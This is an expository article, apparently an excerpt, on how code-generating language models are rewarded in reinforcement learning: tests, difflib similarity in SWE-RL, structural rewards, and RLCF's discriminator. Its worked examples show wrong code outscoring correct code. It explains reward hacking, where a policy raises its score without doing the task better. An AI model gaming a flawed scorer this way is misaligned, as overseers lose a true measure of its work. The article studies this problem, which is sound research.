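# Learned discriminators as reward models for generated code: how they score programs against reference solutions, and when they reward superficial matches

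## How generated code is scored, and the two ways a score can be wrong

Language models learn to write programs in two stages. They first train on existing text and code by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes whole programs, each program receives a number called the reward, and training makes programs with high rewards more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

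The reward usually comes from running the program on tests. It can also come from a reward model, a second trained model that reads the program and returns a score. Many reward models are execution-free: they score code without running it. Some rely on a reference solution, which is a program known or assumed to solve the task. A discriminator is one such reward model, trained to distinguish the policy's programs from reference solutions. Whether these scores can replace tests depends on how often they are wrong and for which programs.

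### The reinforcement learning loop

*Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training* (Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) describes a very simple version of the loop. A small neural network wrote programs one character at a time in a language with only eight commands. An interpreter ran each finished program, and a scoring function compared its output with the correct output. Training used the resulting reward to adjust the network's parameters before the network wrote again.

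Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, applied the same loop to pretrained language models that write Python. Let $D$ be the problem description, $W = (w_1, \dots, w_T)$ a program that the policy samples token by token, $r(W)$ its reward, and $p_\theta$ the probabilities that the policy assigns under its parameters $\theta$. Training minimises the negative of the expected reward, with a gradient of approximately

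$$\nabla_\theta L \approx -\mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(W) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{1:t-1}, D) \Big]$$

The reward is a multiplier in the training formula, so a training step makes every token of a positively rewarded program more likely and every token of a negatively rewarded one less likely, whether the line it belongs to is good or bad. CodeRL gave a program −1.0 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed any test and +1.0 if it passed them all. The formula uses only the number, so a compiler, a test suite or another neural network can supply it.

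Most implementations first subtract a baseline from the reward, so that a program gains probability only if it scored better than usual. Abolafia and colleagues used a moving average of past rewards. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now in wide use, compares the rewards of several programs sampled for the same problem. If all of them get the same reward, the comparison provides no training signal.

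Continuing to train the model to reproduce reference solutions token by token would be simpler than using the loop, but it raises the probability of only one program when many solve the same task. Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018) named this problem program aliasing in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*. Their example uses Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves about a grid. One program repeats three actions (put down a marker, move, turn left) four times. Another repeats the same actions until the robot finds a marker. Both turn the given starting grid into the required final grid, yet a model trained on the first program incurs a high loss for predicting the second. Le and colleagues add that the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens during training but from its own earlier tokens in use, so its errors accumulate.

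A finished program's textual overlap with the reference is a poor measure of whether it works. Le and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found very low correlation between token similarity and correctness. One reason is that edits of about the same size can have different effects. In an example from *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of program pairs, replacing the condition `a < b` with `b > a` leaves the program's behavior unchanged, while replacing it with `b <= a` reverses the condition.

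### Tests as the usual scorer, and their limits

Unit tests avoid this trouble because they supply an input and check the output, so a recursive solution and a looped one earn the same reward if both give the right answers. The result does not depend on another model's judgement, and it is repeatable if the program and its environment are deterministic. *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (Jain, Adiole et al., 2023) calls running code on test cases the most natural way to compute a reward, but builds a reward without it, arguing that wide test coverage is not realistic for the great variety of real code.

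Programming problems with verified tests are scarce. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepCoder, a dataset of such problems, holds about 24,000. Two collections of machine-made problems, rStarCoder and KodCode, hold 418,000 and 447,000, but they lack trusted solutions from which to build demanding tests. Zhu and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with test-based rewards on DeepCoder and on KodCode. The DeepCoder model scored roughly three points higher on average, so training on nearly twice as much data did not make up for KodCode's weaker tests.

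Running code also adds overhead, which is small for a contest problem. But a change to a large code base needs that project's dependencies and a sandbox, an isolated environment where untrusted code can do no damage. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, give the overhead of building a sandbox for each repository as a main reason to look for feedback without execution. Sometimes the code cannot run at all, because it depends on an obsolete system or on software the researchers have no licence to use.

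Pass/fail rewards are also sparse, with almost every program scoring zero on a hard problem. If a policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and training samples eight programs at a time, about 99 groups in 100 will contain no success. Abolafia and colleagues point out that a correct program may have only zero-reward programs around it, so an attempt one character away from success scores no higher than gibberish. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) add in *SWE-RM* that pass/fail results cannot distinguish one success from another or one failure from another. CodeRL's graded rewards help only in part, since a program that fails one test gets −0.3, the same as a program that fails all of them. The tests themselves may also be wrong, for instance by requiring a detail missing from the task description.

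Tests are still a useful signal where good ones exist and take little compute to run. These problems are reasons to want another scorer for the remaining cases, and that scorer needs its own standard for when two different programs count as the same.

### Functional equivalence and its workable substitute

Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same behaviour on every valid input. Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, spell out what the words "behaviour" and "valid" leave open. In a simplified form of their definition, programs $P$ and $Q$ are equivalent when

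$$\forall x \in \mathcal{D}: \quad \mathcal{O}(P(x)) = \mathcal{O}(Q(x))$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of admissible inputs and $\mathcal{O}$ picks out what a caller can observe: the returned value, any error, changes to files or shared data, and whether the program stops. The full definition also includes assumptions about outside libraries and a limit on running time. Two programs can be equivalent under one choice of these terms but not under another.

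No procedure can decide equivalence for all pairs of programs, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. The halting problem is to decide whether any given program $P$ eventually stops on a given input $x$. For any $P$ and $x$, we can write one program that ignores its own input, runs $P$ on $x$ and then returns 0, and another that returns 0 immediately. These two programs are equivalent exactly when $P$ stops on $x$, so deciding whether they are equivalent would also decide whether $P$ stops.

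The result rules out a method that works for all pairs of programs, but some pairs can still be easy to check. Verification tools can prove equivalence for restricted languages or for particular compiler transformations. If there are finitely many possible inputs and both programs always stop, one could in principle test every input, although two 64-bit integers already allow $2^{128}$ combinations. For ordinary code, any scorer that always returns a verdict in finite time will be wrong on some pairs.

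Researchers therefore use a weaker relation. Ugare and Chandra call two patches (sets of line changes to an existing code base) equivalent modulo tests if the repository's test suite gives identical pass and fail outcomes for both. The suite contains the tests that developers added with their own fix and the older tests that must keep passing. Running it determines whether two patches are equivalent in this sense, which provides definite labels for training or evaluating a learned scorer. If a reference patch passes every test, another patch is equivalent to it modulo tests if and only if it also passes every test.

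A test suite checks a program only on the inputs it contains, a limit that *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) describes. Kachroo and colleagues compared 331 patches by an automated coding agent with the developers' own patches. All 331 had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. A system built on a language model flagged 109 as different and proposed inputs to expose the difference. Running both versions confirmed a difference in 94 cases, or 28.4% of all the patches. In one, a change to the web framework Django, both versions return the same value, but the generated one clears a cache for the default alias only.

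That share is only a lower bound, because nobody ran the same check on the patches that the system did not flag. It also doesn't measure how many patches are wrong, because a patch may differ from the developers' version and still do what the issue required. Kachroo and colleagues distinguish between patches that differ and patches that are wrong.

### False accepts and false rejects

A false accept is a high score for a program that is wrong. Take the task of adding up the first *n* digits after the decimal point of *a* divided by *b*. The reference does long division in whole numbers:

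```python
def digit_sum(a, b, n):
    total = 0
    for _ in range(n):
        a = a % b * 10
        total += a // b
    return total
```

A policy might produce this instead:

```python
def digit_sum(a, b, n):
    decimals = str(a / b).split(".")[1]
    return sum(int(d) for d in decimals[:n])
```

The second version is short and readable, and for 10 divided by 3 it gives the right sum for every *n* up to 15. At *n* = 16 it returns 50 instead of 48, because the computer stores 10/3 with limited precision and prints a final 5. This example is based on a pair that Kachroo and colleagues found in EquiBench, labelled "equivalent". Li and colleagues had given that label to pairs of programs that had passed an online judge, a site that tests contest entries automatically. So tests can also produce false accepts. Kachroo and colleagues examined 600 EquiBench pairs with that label and confirmed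 that in 216 of them the programs disagree on some input.

A false reject is a low score for a program that is right. Here the reference computes Fibonacci numbers by recursion:

```python
def fib(n):
    return n if n < 2 else fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
```

and the policy writes a loop:

```python
def fib(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    for _ in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return a
```

The recursive version and the loop share almost no lines after the first, so a scorer that relies on resemblance will give the loop a low score. Yet given enough time and memory, both return the same number for every non-negative integer. For −1, the recursive version returns −1 and the loop returns 0. This difference matters only if negative numbers are valid inputs, so whether the low score is an error depends on the set of valid inputs $\mathcal{D}$.

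Reward models often return a continuous score, with no fixed threshold for accepting a program. With a method such as GRPO, the ranking of programs within a group matters most. If the floating-point program outscores a correct one for the same problem, training moves the policy towards the incorrect one.

Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its reward without doing the task better. False accepts make this possible because training reinforces whatever scores highly, so errors that were rare at the start can become common.

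### Three questions for a learned scorer

Researchers have trained or prompted models to score code on three questions. Even a model that answered any one of these questions perfectly would score some programs incorrectly.

A discriminator can score a program by how closely it resembles reference code. Jain and colleagues trained a discriminator to tell which of two programs came from existing code and which came from the policy. The policy earned a positive reward when the discriminator picked wrongly. This method needs a collection of solved problems but no tests. However, it measures resemblance to human code rather than correctness, and the floating-point program above closely resembles human code.

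One way to score a program is to judge whether it behaves like the reference. Ugare and Chandra gave a language model both patches and the surrounding repository, and had it judge by reading the code, without running it, whether the patches were equivalent modulo tests, meaning that they would pass and fail the same tests. A perfect judge would accept the Fibonacci loop. But if the standard were full functional equivalence, a perfect judge would reject a patch that solves the issue but behaves differently from the developers' version in some harmless way.

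A model can score a program by predicting whether it would pass the tests, which requires no reference solution at scoring time. Le and colleagues trained a model, called a critic, to predict which of four outcomes a program would have when run: compile error, runtime error, failed test or passed test. Zhu and colleagues and Shum and colleagues also took their training labels from test results, then used the trained models to score new code without running it. Gaps in the tests used for labeling carry over into such a model's scores, and the model adds prediction errors of its own. But it can return a graded score, while the tests return only pass or fail.

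### The case for keeping execution in the reward

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and recommends basing the reward on execution whenever an oracle is available. An oracle is anything that can reliably tell right behaviour from wrong, such as a good test suite. Similarity and learned scores should then be used only for shaping, which means adding finer distinctions to make the reward less sparse. When execution takes a lot of time or compute, the paper recommends using it selectively, as a gate. When execution is impossible, it allows a substitute, provided designers check whether the substitute tracks real success and don't treat it as evidence of correctness.

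They also warn against combining the signals in a weighted sum. For example, with a weight of 0.3 on passing the tests and 0.7 on similarity, a failing near-copy of the reference with a similarity of 0.95 scores about 0.67, while a passing program with a similarity of 0.2 scores only 0.44. A gate prevents this by counting similarity only if the code passes the tests.

Masud and colleagues ran no experiments, so they base their advice on how published systems have performed and on an argument about what each signal measures. The advice allows for learned scorers when a problem has no usable tests or when running a repository's tests is impractical. It is harder to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' report that, on contest problems, a learned score can train a better policy than good tests that are already available.

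## Rewarding textual similarity to the reference: SWE-RL

The simplest way to use a reference solution is to reward a generated program for how much text it shares with the reference. This kind of scorer isn't learned, so its errors come from superficial matching alone. In *SWE-RL*, Wei and colleagues (2025) at Meta used one to train a language model to fix issues in real software projects.

SWE-RL's training data came from the public history of open-source projects: code snapshots, reported issues and pull requests (changes proposed for a project's maintainers to review). Each problem pairs an issue with the developers' patch for it. Because the reward only compares two pieces of text, nobody has to install the project's dependencies or build a sandbox, and pull requests without usable tests can still be used.

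### From patch to reward

The policy reads the issue and the relevant code, reasons in writing and then proposes its edits. If the answer does not follow the required format, the reward is −1. Otherwise the reward is the similarity between the resulting patch and the developers' patch:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the answer is malformed} \\ \text{ratio}(\text{generated patch},\ \text{developers' patch}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

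The ratio comes from difflib, a standard Python module for comparing files and other sequences. The Python documentation's *difflib* page defines it as

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the total number of characters in both texts. Identical texts score 1 and texts with nothing in common score 0. To find $M$, difflib looks for the longest unbroken stretch that both texts contain. It then repeats the search in whatever lies to the left of that stretch and in whatever lies to the right, until nothing more matches.

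Suppose the reference is the line `return a <= b`, which has 13 characters including spaces, and the policy writes `return a < b`, which has 12. The longest shared stretch is `return a <`, with 10 characters. After that, both lines have a space and a `b`, so $M = 12$ and $T = 25$. The score is 24/25, or 0.96, although the policy's line gives the wrong answer whenever *a* equals *b*.

Now suppose the policy writes `return not b < a`. On integers this is correct, since *a* is at most *b* exactly when *b* is not less than *a*. The two lines share `return` and the space after it (7 characters), then a space and `<` (2 characters), then one more space. That gives $M = 10$ and $T = 29$, and a score of 20/29, or about 0.69. Two more candidates complete the picture:

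| Generated line | Correct on integers? | $M$ | $T$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return a < b` | no | 12 | 25 | 0.96 |
| `return a >= b` | no | 12 | 26 | 0.92 |
| `return b >= a` | yes | 10 | 26 | 0.77 |
| `return not b < a` | yes | 10 | 29 | 0.69 |

Both wrong lines outscore both right ones. If these four were a group in GRPO, their average reward would be about 0.84, and the training step would make the two wrong lines more likely and the two right ones less likely. If the group also contained the exact reference, the training step would make that more likely too, but it would still penalise the correct rewrites.

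The ratio can depend on the order of the arguments, as the Python documentation warns. With the generated line first, `return not b < a` scores 18/29, or 0.62, because difflib breaks a tie between two equally long stretches differently and then matches fewer characters. By default, once a sequence is at least 200 items long, difflib also treats an item as junk if its repeats make up more than 1% of the sequence. Most common letters pass that threshold in a long patch, so a character-by-character comparison only makes sense with this default switched off.

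One-line examples exaggerate the problem, since a single character accounts for much of what such a line does. But the errors also occur with real patches. Ugare and Chandra found difflib only about 73% accurate as a test of whether two real patches are equivalent.

### What training on similarity achieved

The trained model, Llama3-SWE-RL-70B, started from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. It resolved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, which Wei and colleagues describe as the best result reported at the time for models under 100 billion parameters.

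That figure depends partly on running tests, although the reward didn't involve executing code. For each issue, the system generated 500 candidate patches and up to 30 tests meant to reproduce the problem, then used the tests to help choose which patch to submit. With 20 candidates instead of 500, the share fell to 33.6%. With one reproduction test instead of 30, it was 38.8%.

A narrower experiment isolates the reward better. Wei and colleagues trained a second version with an exact-match reward, which gave 1 for a patch identical to the developers' and 0 for any other well-formed patch. They then gave both models the files that needed changing and let each make a single attempt per issue:

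| Reward | Answers in the correct format | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 94.2% | 29.0% |
| Graded similarity | 95.6% | 34.8% |

The model trained with the graded reward fixed 29 more of the 500 issues than the exact-match model. The training curves suggest why. The average exact-match reward was still close to zero when training ended, because developers' patches vary so much that the policy almost never reproduced one exactly. In most groups of attempts, rewards would therefore have differed only between malformed and well-formed answers. Learning the format probably accounts for much of the exact-match model's 29.0%. Graded similarity also distinguishes a patch that changes the right lines from one that changes something unrelated, even if both are wrong.

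Training on issues did not damage the model's other abilities, and it improved some of them. On CRUXEval, scores rose from 61.9 to 75.5 for predicting a short program's output and from 60.5 to 71.6 for predicting the input that produced a given output. On HumanEval+, a set of short function-writing tasks with extensive tests, the score rose from 76.2 to 79.9. The gain on the MATH benchmark, from 63.2 to 73.7, is less impressive than it looks because the original model already scored 70.9 when the graders accepted answers in a second format. Another version of the model, trained to imitate examples of issue solving, general coding and dialogue, got worse on several of these benchmarks, including HumanEval+, where its score fell to 73.2.

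So a reward that ranks `return a < b` above a correct rewrite can still train a model to program better. The experiments do not show how much better the policy would have become with a reward that recognised correct rewrites, because they compared the similarity reward only with exact match, which is stricter still. Wei and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that comparing text may keep the policy from exploring solutions that work equally well but look different.

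### Comparing structure instead of characters

Some of the differences that lower a character ratio are plainly irrelevant, such as spacing. An obvious repair is to compare the structure of the two programs, and this idea is older than SWE-RL. Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built it into a system called PPOCoder, whose reward at the end of each program is

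$$R = R_{\text{run}} + \frac{\text{matched subtrees}}{\text{subtrees in reference}} + \frac{\text{matched data-flow edges}}{\text{data-flow edges in reference}} - \beta\, R_{\text{KL}}$$

$R_{\text{run}}$ takes the same four values as in CodeRL when unit tests exist. Otherwise, it is +1 if the program compiles and −1 if it doesn't. The first fraction compares syntax trees, which represent a program's grammatical structure, such as a loop inside a function. The second compares data-flow graphs, in which an edge from variable $x$ to variable $y$ means that $y$ gets its value from $x$. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes drift from the pretrained model.

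These measures forgive more than a character ratio does, though some of what they forgive matters:

| Change to the program | Character ratio | Syntax tree | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different spacing | falls | unaffected | unaffected |
| Variables renamed throughout | falls | unaffected if the comparison ignores names | unaffected if the comparison ignores names |
| `<=` becomes `<` | barely falls | barely falls, or unaffected if the tree omits operators | unaffected |
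| Recursion rewritten as a loop | falls sharply | falls sharply | usually falls |

Structural matching barely penalizes the bug in the third row, but it does penalize the harmless rewrite in the fourth. A comparison that ignores names also can't distinguish `return a <= b` from `return b <= a`. Both fractions divide by the reference's count alone, so a program that contains nearly everything in the reference still scores high if it adds a harmful line.

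Masud and colleagues' objection to adding similarity to test results also applies to this sum. Structural overlap can add up to 2 points, while passing all the tests instead of failing one adds only 1.3, so a near-copy of the reference that fails a test can outscore a program that passes them all.

The results mainly show that PPOCoder learned to write code that compiles. In one task, the model had to fill in the last 25 tokens of a Python function. Training CodeT5, a model with 220 million parameters, with PPOCoder raised the share of completions that compiled from 52.14% to 97.68%. The share that matched the original code exactly barely changed, going from 42.61% to 42.63%. Shojaee and colleagues reasonably take the steady match rate as evidence that the policy had not found some trivial code that always compiles. But the task came without tests, so the results don't show how many of the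 newly compiling completions did what the original did.

Results were similar for translation between six programming languages. Compile rates rose by 6 to 22 points depending on the language, while CodeBLEU, an overlap score that includes syntax-tree and data-flow matching, moved by less than one point in every case. The structural terms may have served less as a target than as a way to make the sparse compiler signal easier to learn from. In an experiment on translation between Java and Python, the compiler signal alone improved the compile rate only slightly. Adding the structural terms improved it further, and syntax trees helped more than data flow.

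On APPS, a collection of programming problems with tests, training raised the share of problems a larger CodeT5 solved in one attempt from 1.30% to 1.74%. CodeRL, whose reward has no structural terms, reached 1.71% from the same starting model. The two systems also differ in their training algorithms, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the structural terms, but the small gap suggests they added little once tests were available.

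### Rewards for diffusion code models

The models so far write a program from left to right, one token after another. A diffusion language model starts instead from a sequence of blanks and fills it in over many steps, in any order. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, used two such models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, to compare similarity with four other rewards under the same training set-up:

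- **Format:** 1 if code can be extracted from the answer at all.
- **Syntax:** 1 if that code parses.
- **Static checking:** the score from Pylint, a tool that inspects Python code without running it for undefined names, unreachable lines, poor style and similar faults.
- **Similarity:** a weighted average of token overlap with the reference (30%) and syntax-tree overlap (70%).
- **Tests:** the share of unit tests passed.

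They split the training problems into easy, medium and hard sets by how often an existing model had solved them. In the evaluation, they counted a problem as solved only if each of three separate attempts passed every test. The table shows results on HumanEval, a set of short functions, and LiveCodeBench, a set of harder contest problems. The DiffuCoder figures come from training on the hard set.

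| Reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Format | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Syntax | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Static checking | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |

The headline result is DiffuCoder's rise on HumanEval from 53.9 to 67.1 when static checking replaced the tests. Pylint doesn't check whether code does the task, so a tidy function that returns the wrong value can get a high score. But the format reward, which only requires the answer to contain some code, already reaches 65.2. Static checking adds 1.9 points, or about three of HumanEval's 164 problems, and each figure comes from a single training run. The comparison also omits the models' scores from before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether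 the tests failed to improve DiffuCoder or made it worse.

The best reward depended on problem difficulty. When Ouyang and colleagues trained on easy problems, similarity gave the highest HumanEval score of any single reward, 63.2. On the medium set, mixtures of several rewards did best, and on the hard set static checking did. This may be because easy problems tend to have short solutions with few sensible variants, so a program that resembles the reference has a good chance of being right. Hard problems allow more approaches, and an incorrect program can share much of the reference's structure. The pattern was not uniform. On LiveCodeBench, static checking did little for Dream-Coder, and the format reward did best.

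### Why a crude reward can help, and when it stops helping

On DiffuCoder's hard problems, nearly every attempt failed, so the test-based reward stayed near zero and gave the policy little to learn from. A crude score at least varies between attempts. It can misjudge many individual programs and still be useful, as long as better attempts score higher on average. A policy that often leaves out an import or edits the wrong file has much to gain from such a score.

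Another experiment by Ouyang and colleagues supports this explanation. They kept the tests as the reward but showed DiffuCoder part of the reference solution during training, so that it had less to write. When they revealed the first half, its HumanEval score rose from 53.9 to 68.9 without hints during evaluation, slightly above the static-checking result. Apparently the tests were already an adequate reward, but the policy had produced too few attempts worth rewarding. Revealing half the tokens at random, however, gave a score of only 54.5.

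The same reasoning suggests that a similarity reward becomes less useful as the policy improves. Early on, most attempts are far from the reference, and moving closer usually means fixing an error. Later, more of the remaining differences resemble the worked example, where a wrong line differs from the reference by one character and a correct line looks quite different.

Adding crude scores to the test reward doesn't reliably solve this problem. Every mixture that Ouyang and colleagues tried on DiffuCoder lowered its LiveCodeBench score, from 14.9 with tests alone to between 8.4 and 10.8. The total reward rose during training, mostly because the policy quickly satisfied the format and syntax terms, while the share of tests passed hardly changed. Dream-Coder started from a much lower score of 3.6, and a mixture of all five rewards raised it to 11.1.

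These results don't show that static checking would beat tests for models that write from left to right. Both models in the study were diffusion models, and they wrote programs of at most 256 tokens. The advantage of static checking also depended on the test-based reward being almost always zero. A model of either kind that already solves a fair share of its training problems gets a usable signal from the tests, and Pylint adds no information about the task. Avoiding execution also saved little time, cutting each round of generation and scoring from 29.3 seconds to 26.5.

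## A discriminator trained to tell generated code from the reference: RLCF

A fixed similarity measure applies the same rule to every difference from the reference, whether it is a renamed variable or a reversed comparison. A trained discriminator could do better because it trains on many reference solutions and many of the policy's attempts, and can learn which differences tend to distinguish the two. In 2023, Jain and colleagues combined a discriminator with a compiler in a method they called reinforcement learning from compiler feedback (RLCF). The compiler rejects invalid code, and the discriminator scores the rest.

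Jain and colleagues apply RLCF between pretraining and task-specific fine-tuning, a stage they call coarse-tuning. Tests are usually unavailable at that stage.

### From a program to its reward

The training data, CodeNetJava, contains about 75,000 Java programs that solve roughly 250 programming problems. Jain and colleagues made each exercise by cutting a program at a random point inside a method. The part before the cut is the prompt $x$, and the rest of the method is the reference $y$. The policy writes its own completion, $y'$.

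RLCF first checks whether the completion compiles. If it doesn't, it gets a reward of −1, however closely it resembles the reference. Jain and colleagues also penalised unused variables.

RLCF uses the compiler's report of roughly where an error is to decide where to apply the penalty. In one published example, the task is to add up a diner's satisfaction points at a buffet. The policy declares an array called `A` and later writes `sum += B[a[i]];`, although neither `B` nor `a` exists. The compiler flags `B` first, so RLCF cuts the completion off right after `sum += B` and assigns the −1 reward to that last token, which keeps the code after the error from being penalized. Code long before the error is penalized only slightly, because the training algorithm reduces the direct effect of an unexpected final reward by about 6% per token. Fifty tokens before the error, only about 5% of that effect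 remains.

If the completion compiles, the discriminator scores it against the reference:

$$D(x, y', y) = \tanh\big(s(x, y') - s(x, y)\big)$$

CodeBERT, a language model pretrained on code and natural language, turns the prompt and a program into a vector. A small neural network then turns the vector into the score $s$, which is higher the more the program looks like a reference. Tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and maps 0 to 0.

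The last part of the reward is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Each token $y'_j$ receives

$$r_j = -\beta \log \frac{p_{\theta'}(y'_j \mid x, y'_{<j})}{p_{\theta}(y'_j \mid x, y'_{<j})}$$

where $\theta'$ are the policy's current parameters and $\theta$ those it had when reinforcement learning began. The last token also receives the score from the compiler or discriminator. With $\beta$ at its initial value of 0.1, a token that has become twice as likely costs about 0.07. Thirty such tokens cost about 2.1, which is more than the whole distance between the worst and best possible scores. RLCF adjusts $\beta$ during training, but the policy clearly can't move far from its starting point without paying for it.

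### How the discriminator learns

The discriminator's training begins with CodeBERT alone. Jain and colleagues wanted it to give similar vectors to programs that do the same thing in different ways, so that the policy could earn a good score without copying the reference. They used a triplet loss, which compares three programs at a time:

$$L = \lVert e_a - e_p \rVert^2 - \lVert e_a - e_n \rVert^2 + 0.5$$

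Here $e_a$ is CodeBERT's vector for one solution to a problem, $e_p$ (the positive) is the vector for another solution to the same problem, and $e_n$ (the negative) is the vector for code for a different problem. Lowering the loss pulls the vectors for the two solutions together and pushes the vector for the unrelated code away.

A triplet loss normally has a floor at zero, so training stops adjusting a triplet once the negative is farther away than the positive by a set margin, here 0.5. Jain and colleagues print the formula without the floor. If the squared distances are 0.4 to the positive and 2 to the negative, the printed loss is −1.1, and training could keep lowering it by pushing the negative farther away. Without the floor, the 0.5 would be a constant with no effect on training. The floor may be missing only from the printed formula.

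The choice of negatives matters more. Code that sorts a list and code that tests for a right triangle differ in obvious ways, so CodeBERT can separate them by topic without detecting a wrong comparison or a missing line. This stage trains the discriminator to judge whether a program is relevant to the task, and a program with one small bug is usually as relevant as the correct version.

The whole discriminator then trains on completions sampled from the policy. Its parameters $\omega$ change so as to minimise

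$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p_\theta}\Big[\tanh\big(s_\omega(x,y') - s_\omega(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

The discriminator learns to give references high values of $s$ and the policy's completions low ones. The policy is later trained to raise $s$ for its completions, so the two have opposed objectives.

At this stage the discriminator is trained on realistic mistakes, because a small policy makes plenty of them. But the training signal depends only on whether a program came from the policy or the reference, so the objective lowers the scores of the policy's correct completions as well as its faulty ones. As printed, the objective also covers completions that don't compile, so the discriminator may use some of its capacity to detect errors that the compiler catches anyway.

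Jain and colleagues tried both freezing the discriminator once reinforcement learning began and continuing to update it on the policy's latest completions. Updating it should make it harder for the policy to exploit a fixed weakness, because once a trick becomes common, the discriminator can learn to treat it as a sign that the policy wrote the program.

### What the formula rewards

In RLCF, an exact copy of the reference gets a score of 0, because the two values of $s$ are identical. SWE-RL gives such a copy the maximum score of 1. A completion gets a positive score in RLCF only if the discriminator rates it as more typical of reference code than the reference itself.

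The discriminator scores the candidate and the reference separately, and the formula compares them only by subtracting one score from the other. For a given prompt, the reference's score is the same for every candidate, and tanh preserves order. The reference can therefore shift all the candidates' final scores but cannot change how they rank.

Take two candidates with $s$ values of 1.5 and −1:

| $s$ of the reference | Score of the candidate at 1.5 | Score of the candidate at −1 | Difference |
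|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | −0.76 | 1.67 |
| 2 | −0.46 | −1.00 | 0.53 |
| 4 | −0.99 | −1.00 | 0.01 |

The candidate at 1.5 wins every time. It would still win if we replaced the reference with a completely different program, even one that does exactly what the second candidate does.

The reference does change the size of the difference between the two candidates' rewards. When the reference scores far above both candidates, tanh flattens out and they receive almost the same reward. A discriminator that easily recognises everything the policy writes therefore provides very little training signal, much like a test suite that every program fails. The rewards also end up close to the −1 given for a compilation error, so the policy gains little from making the code compile.

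RLCF's discriminator reads the two programs separately, which makes small bugs hard to catch. If the reference has `return a <= b` and the candidate has `return a < b`, the difference is obvious side by side, but the discriminator has to detect the candidate's error with only the prompt to check it against. If it gives both versions nearly the same $s$, the subtraction gives a score near 0, far above what most failed attempts would get.

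Correct code in an unusual style has a different problem, which would remain even if the discriminator were perfect at its own task. Consider two programs $a$ and $b$ for one prompt. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the policy writes each one and $\rho$ the probability that a human does. Collecting the terms of the objective in which this pair appears gives

$$\big[\pi(a)\,\rho(b) - \pi(b)\,\rho(a)\big]\,\tanh\big(s(a) - s(b)\big)$$

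This is lowest when $s$ scores $a$ above $b$ in every case where $\rho(a)/\pi(a) > \rho(b)/\pi(b)$. An ideal discriminator therefore ranks programs by the ratio of how often people write them to how often the policy does. Whether a program works has no direct effect on this ratio.

Suppose that 95% of human solutions to a task use a loop and 5% use recursion, while the policy uses each half the time, always correctly. The ratio of human to policy frequency is 1.9 for the loop and 0.1 for recursion, so the discriminator scores the loop higher. Training then reduces the policy's use of recursion until it appears in only 5% of its solutions.

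If every reference is correct, no wrong program appears among them, so a wrong program's ratio is 0 and an ideal discriminator ranks it last. But a correct program that nobody in the collection wrote also has a ratio of 0, so even an ideal discriminator would reject it. A real discriminator accepts wrong programs only to the extent that it falls short of the ideal, and a near-copy of a reference with one bug is an obvious case where it could fail.

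### The right-triangle example

Jain and colleagues illustrate the scores with a task in which the program reads several sets of three side lengths and prints YES for each set that forms a right triangle and NO for the others. The prompt contains the task description and the start of a loop over the sets. The reference reads three numbers, sorts them and checks whether the squares of the two shorter sides add up to the square of the longest.

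One policy, based on the CodeGen model, wrote a correct completion that rightly received a high score of +1. The completion reads the numbers one by one instead of in an inner loop, and it swaps the two sides of the equation. It closes the input only after the loop has ended, so it handles every data set.

It is less clear that the score reflects equivalence. Two programs with equal $s$ would have produced 0. For a score that rounds to +1, the completion's $s$ must have been at least 1.8 higher than the reference's. Both programs perform the same check, so something other than behaviour must have caused the difference.

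The other published completion came from a policy based on CodeT5 and scored below 0. It adds the two shorter sides together and then compares products in nested conditions. For positive side lengths, the program never reaches the lines that record an answer, so it prints the same word for every triangle. It also uses a variable, `ir`, that neither the completion nor the visible part of the prompt declares. Jain and colleagues present the code as compilable, which would require a declaration elsewhere in the class.

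Both scores are in the right direction, but both programs are easy to judge because the correct one closely follows the reference and the wrong one is visibly strange. Two other kinds of program would have been more informative, but Jain and colleagues show no scores for cases like these. One is the reference without the line that sorts the sides, which looks nearly the same but answers correctly for 3, 4, 5 and wrongly for 5, 3, 4. The other skips the sorting and checks whether twice the square of the longest side equals the sum of all three squares, which is correct but looks unlike the reference.

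They also never measured how often the discriminator scores a correct program above an incorrect one when both compile. Its false-accept and false-reject rates are therefore unknown, and the evidence that it works comes from the policies it helped train.

### What happened to the policies

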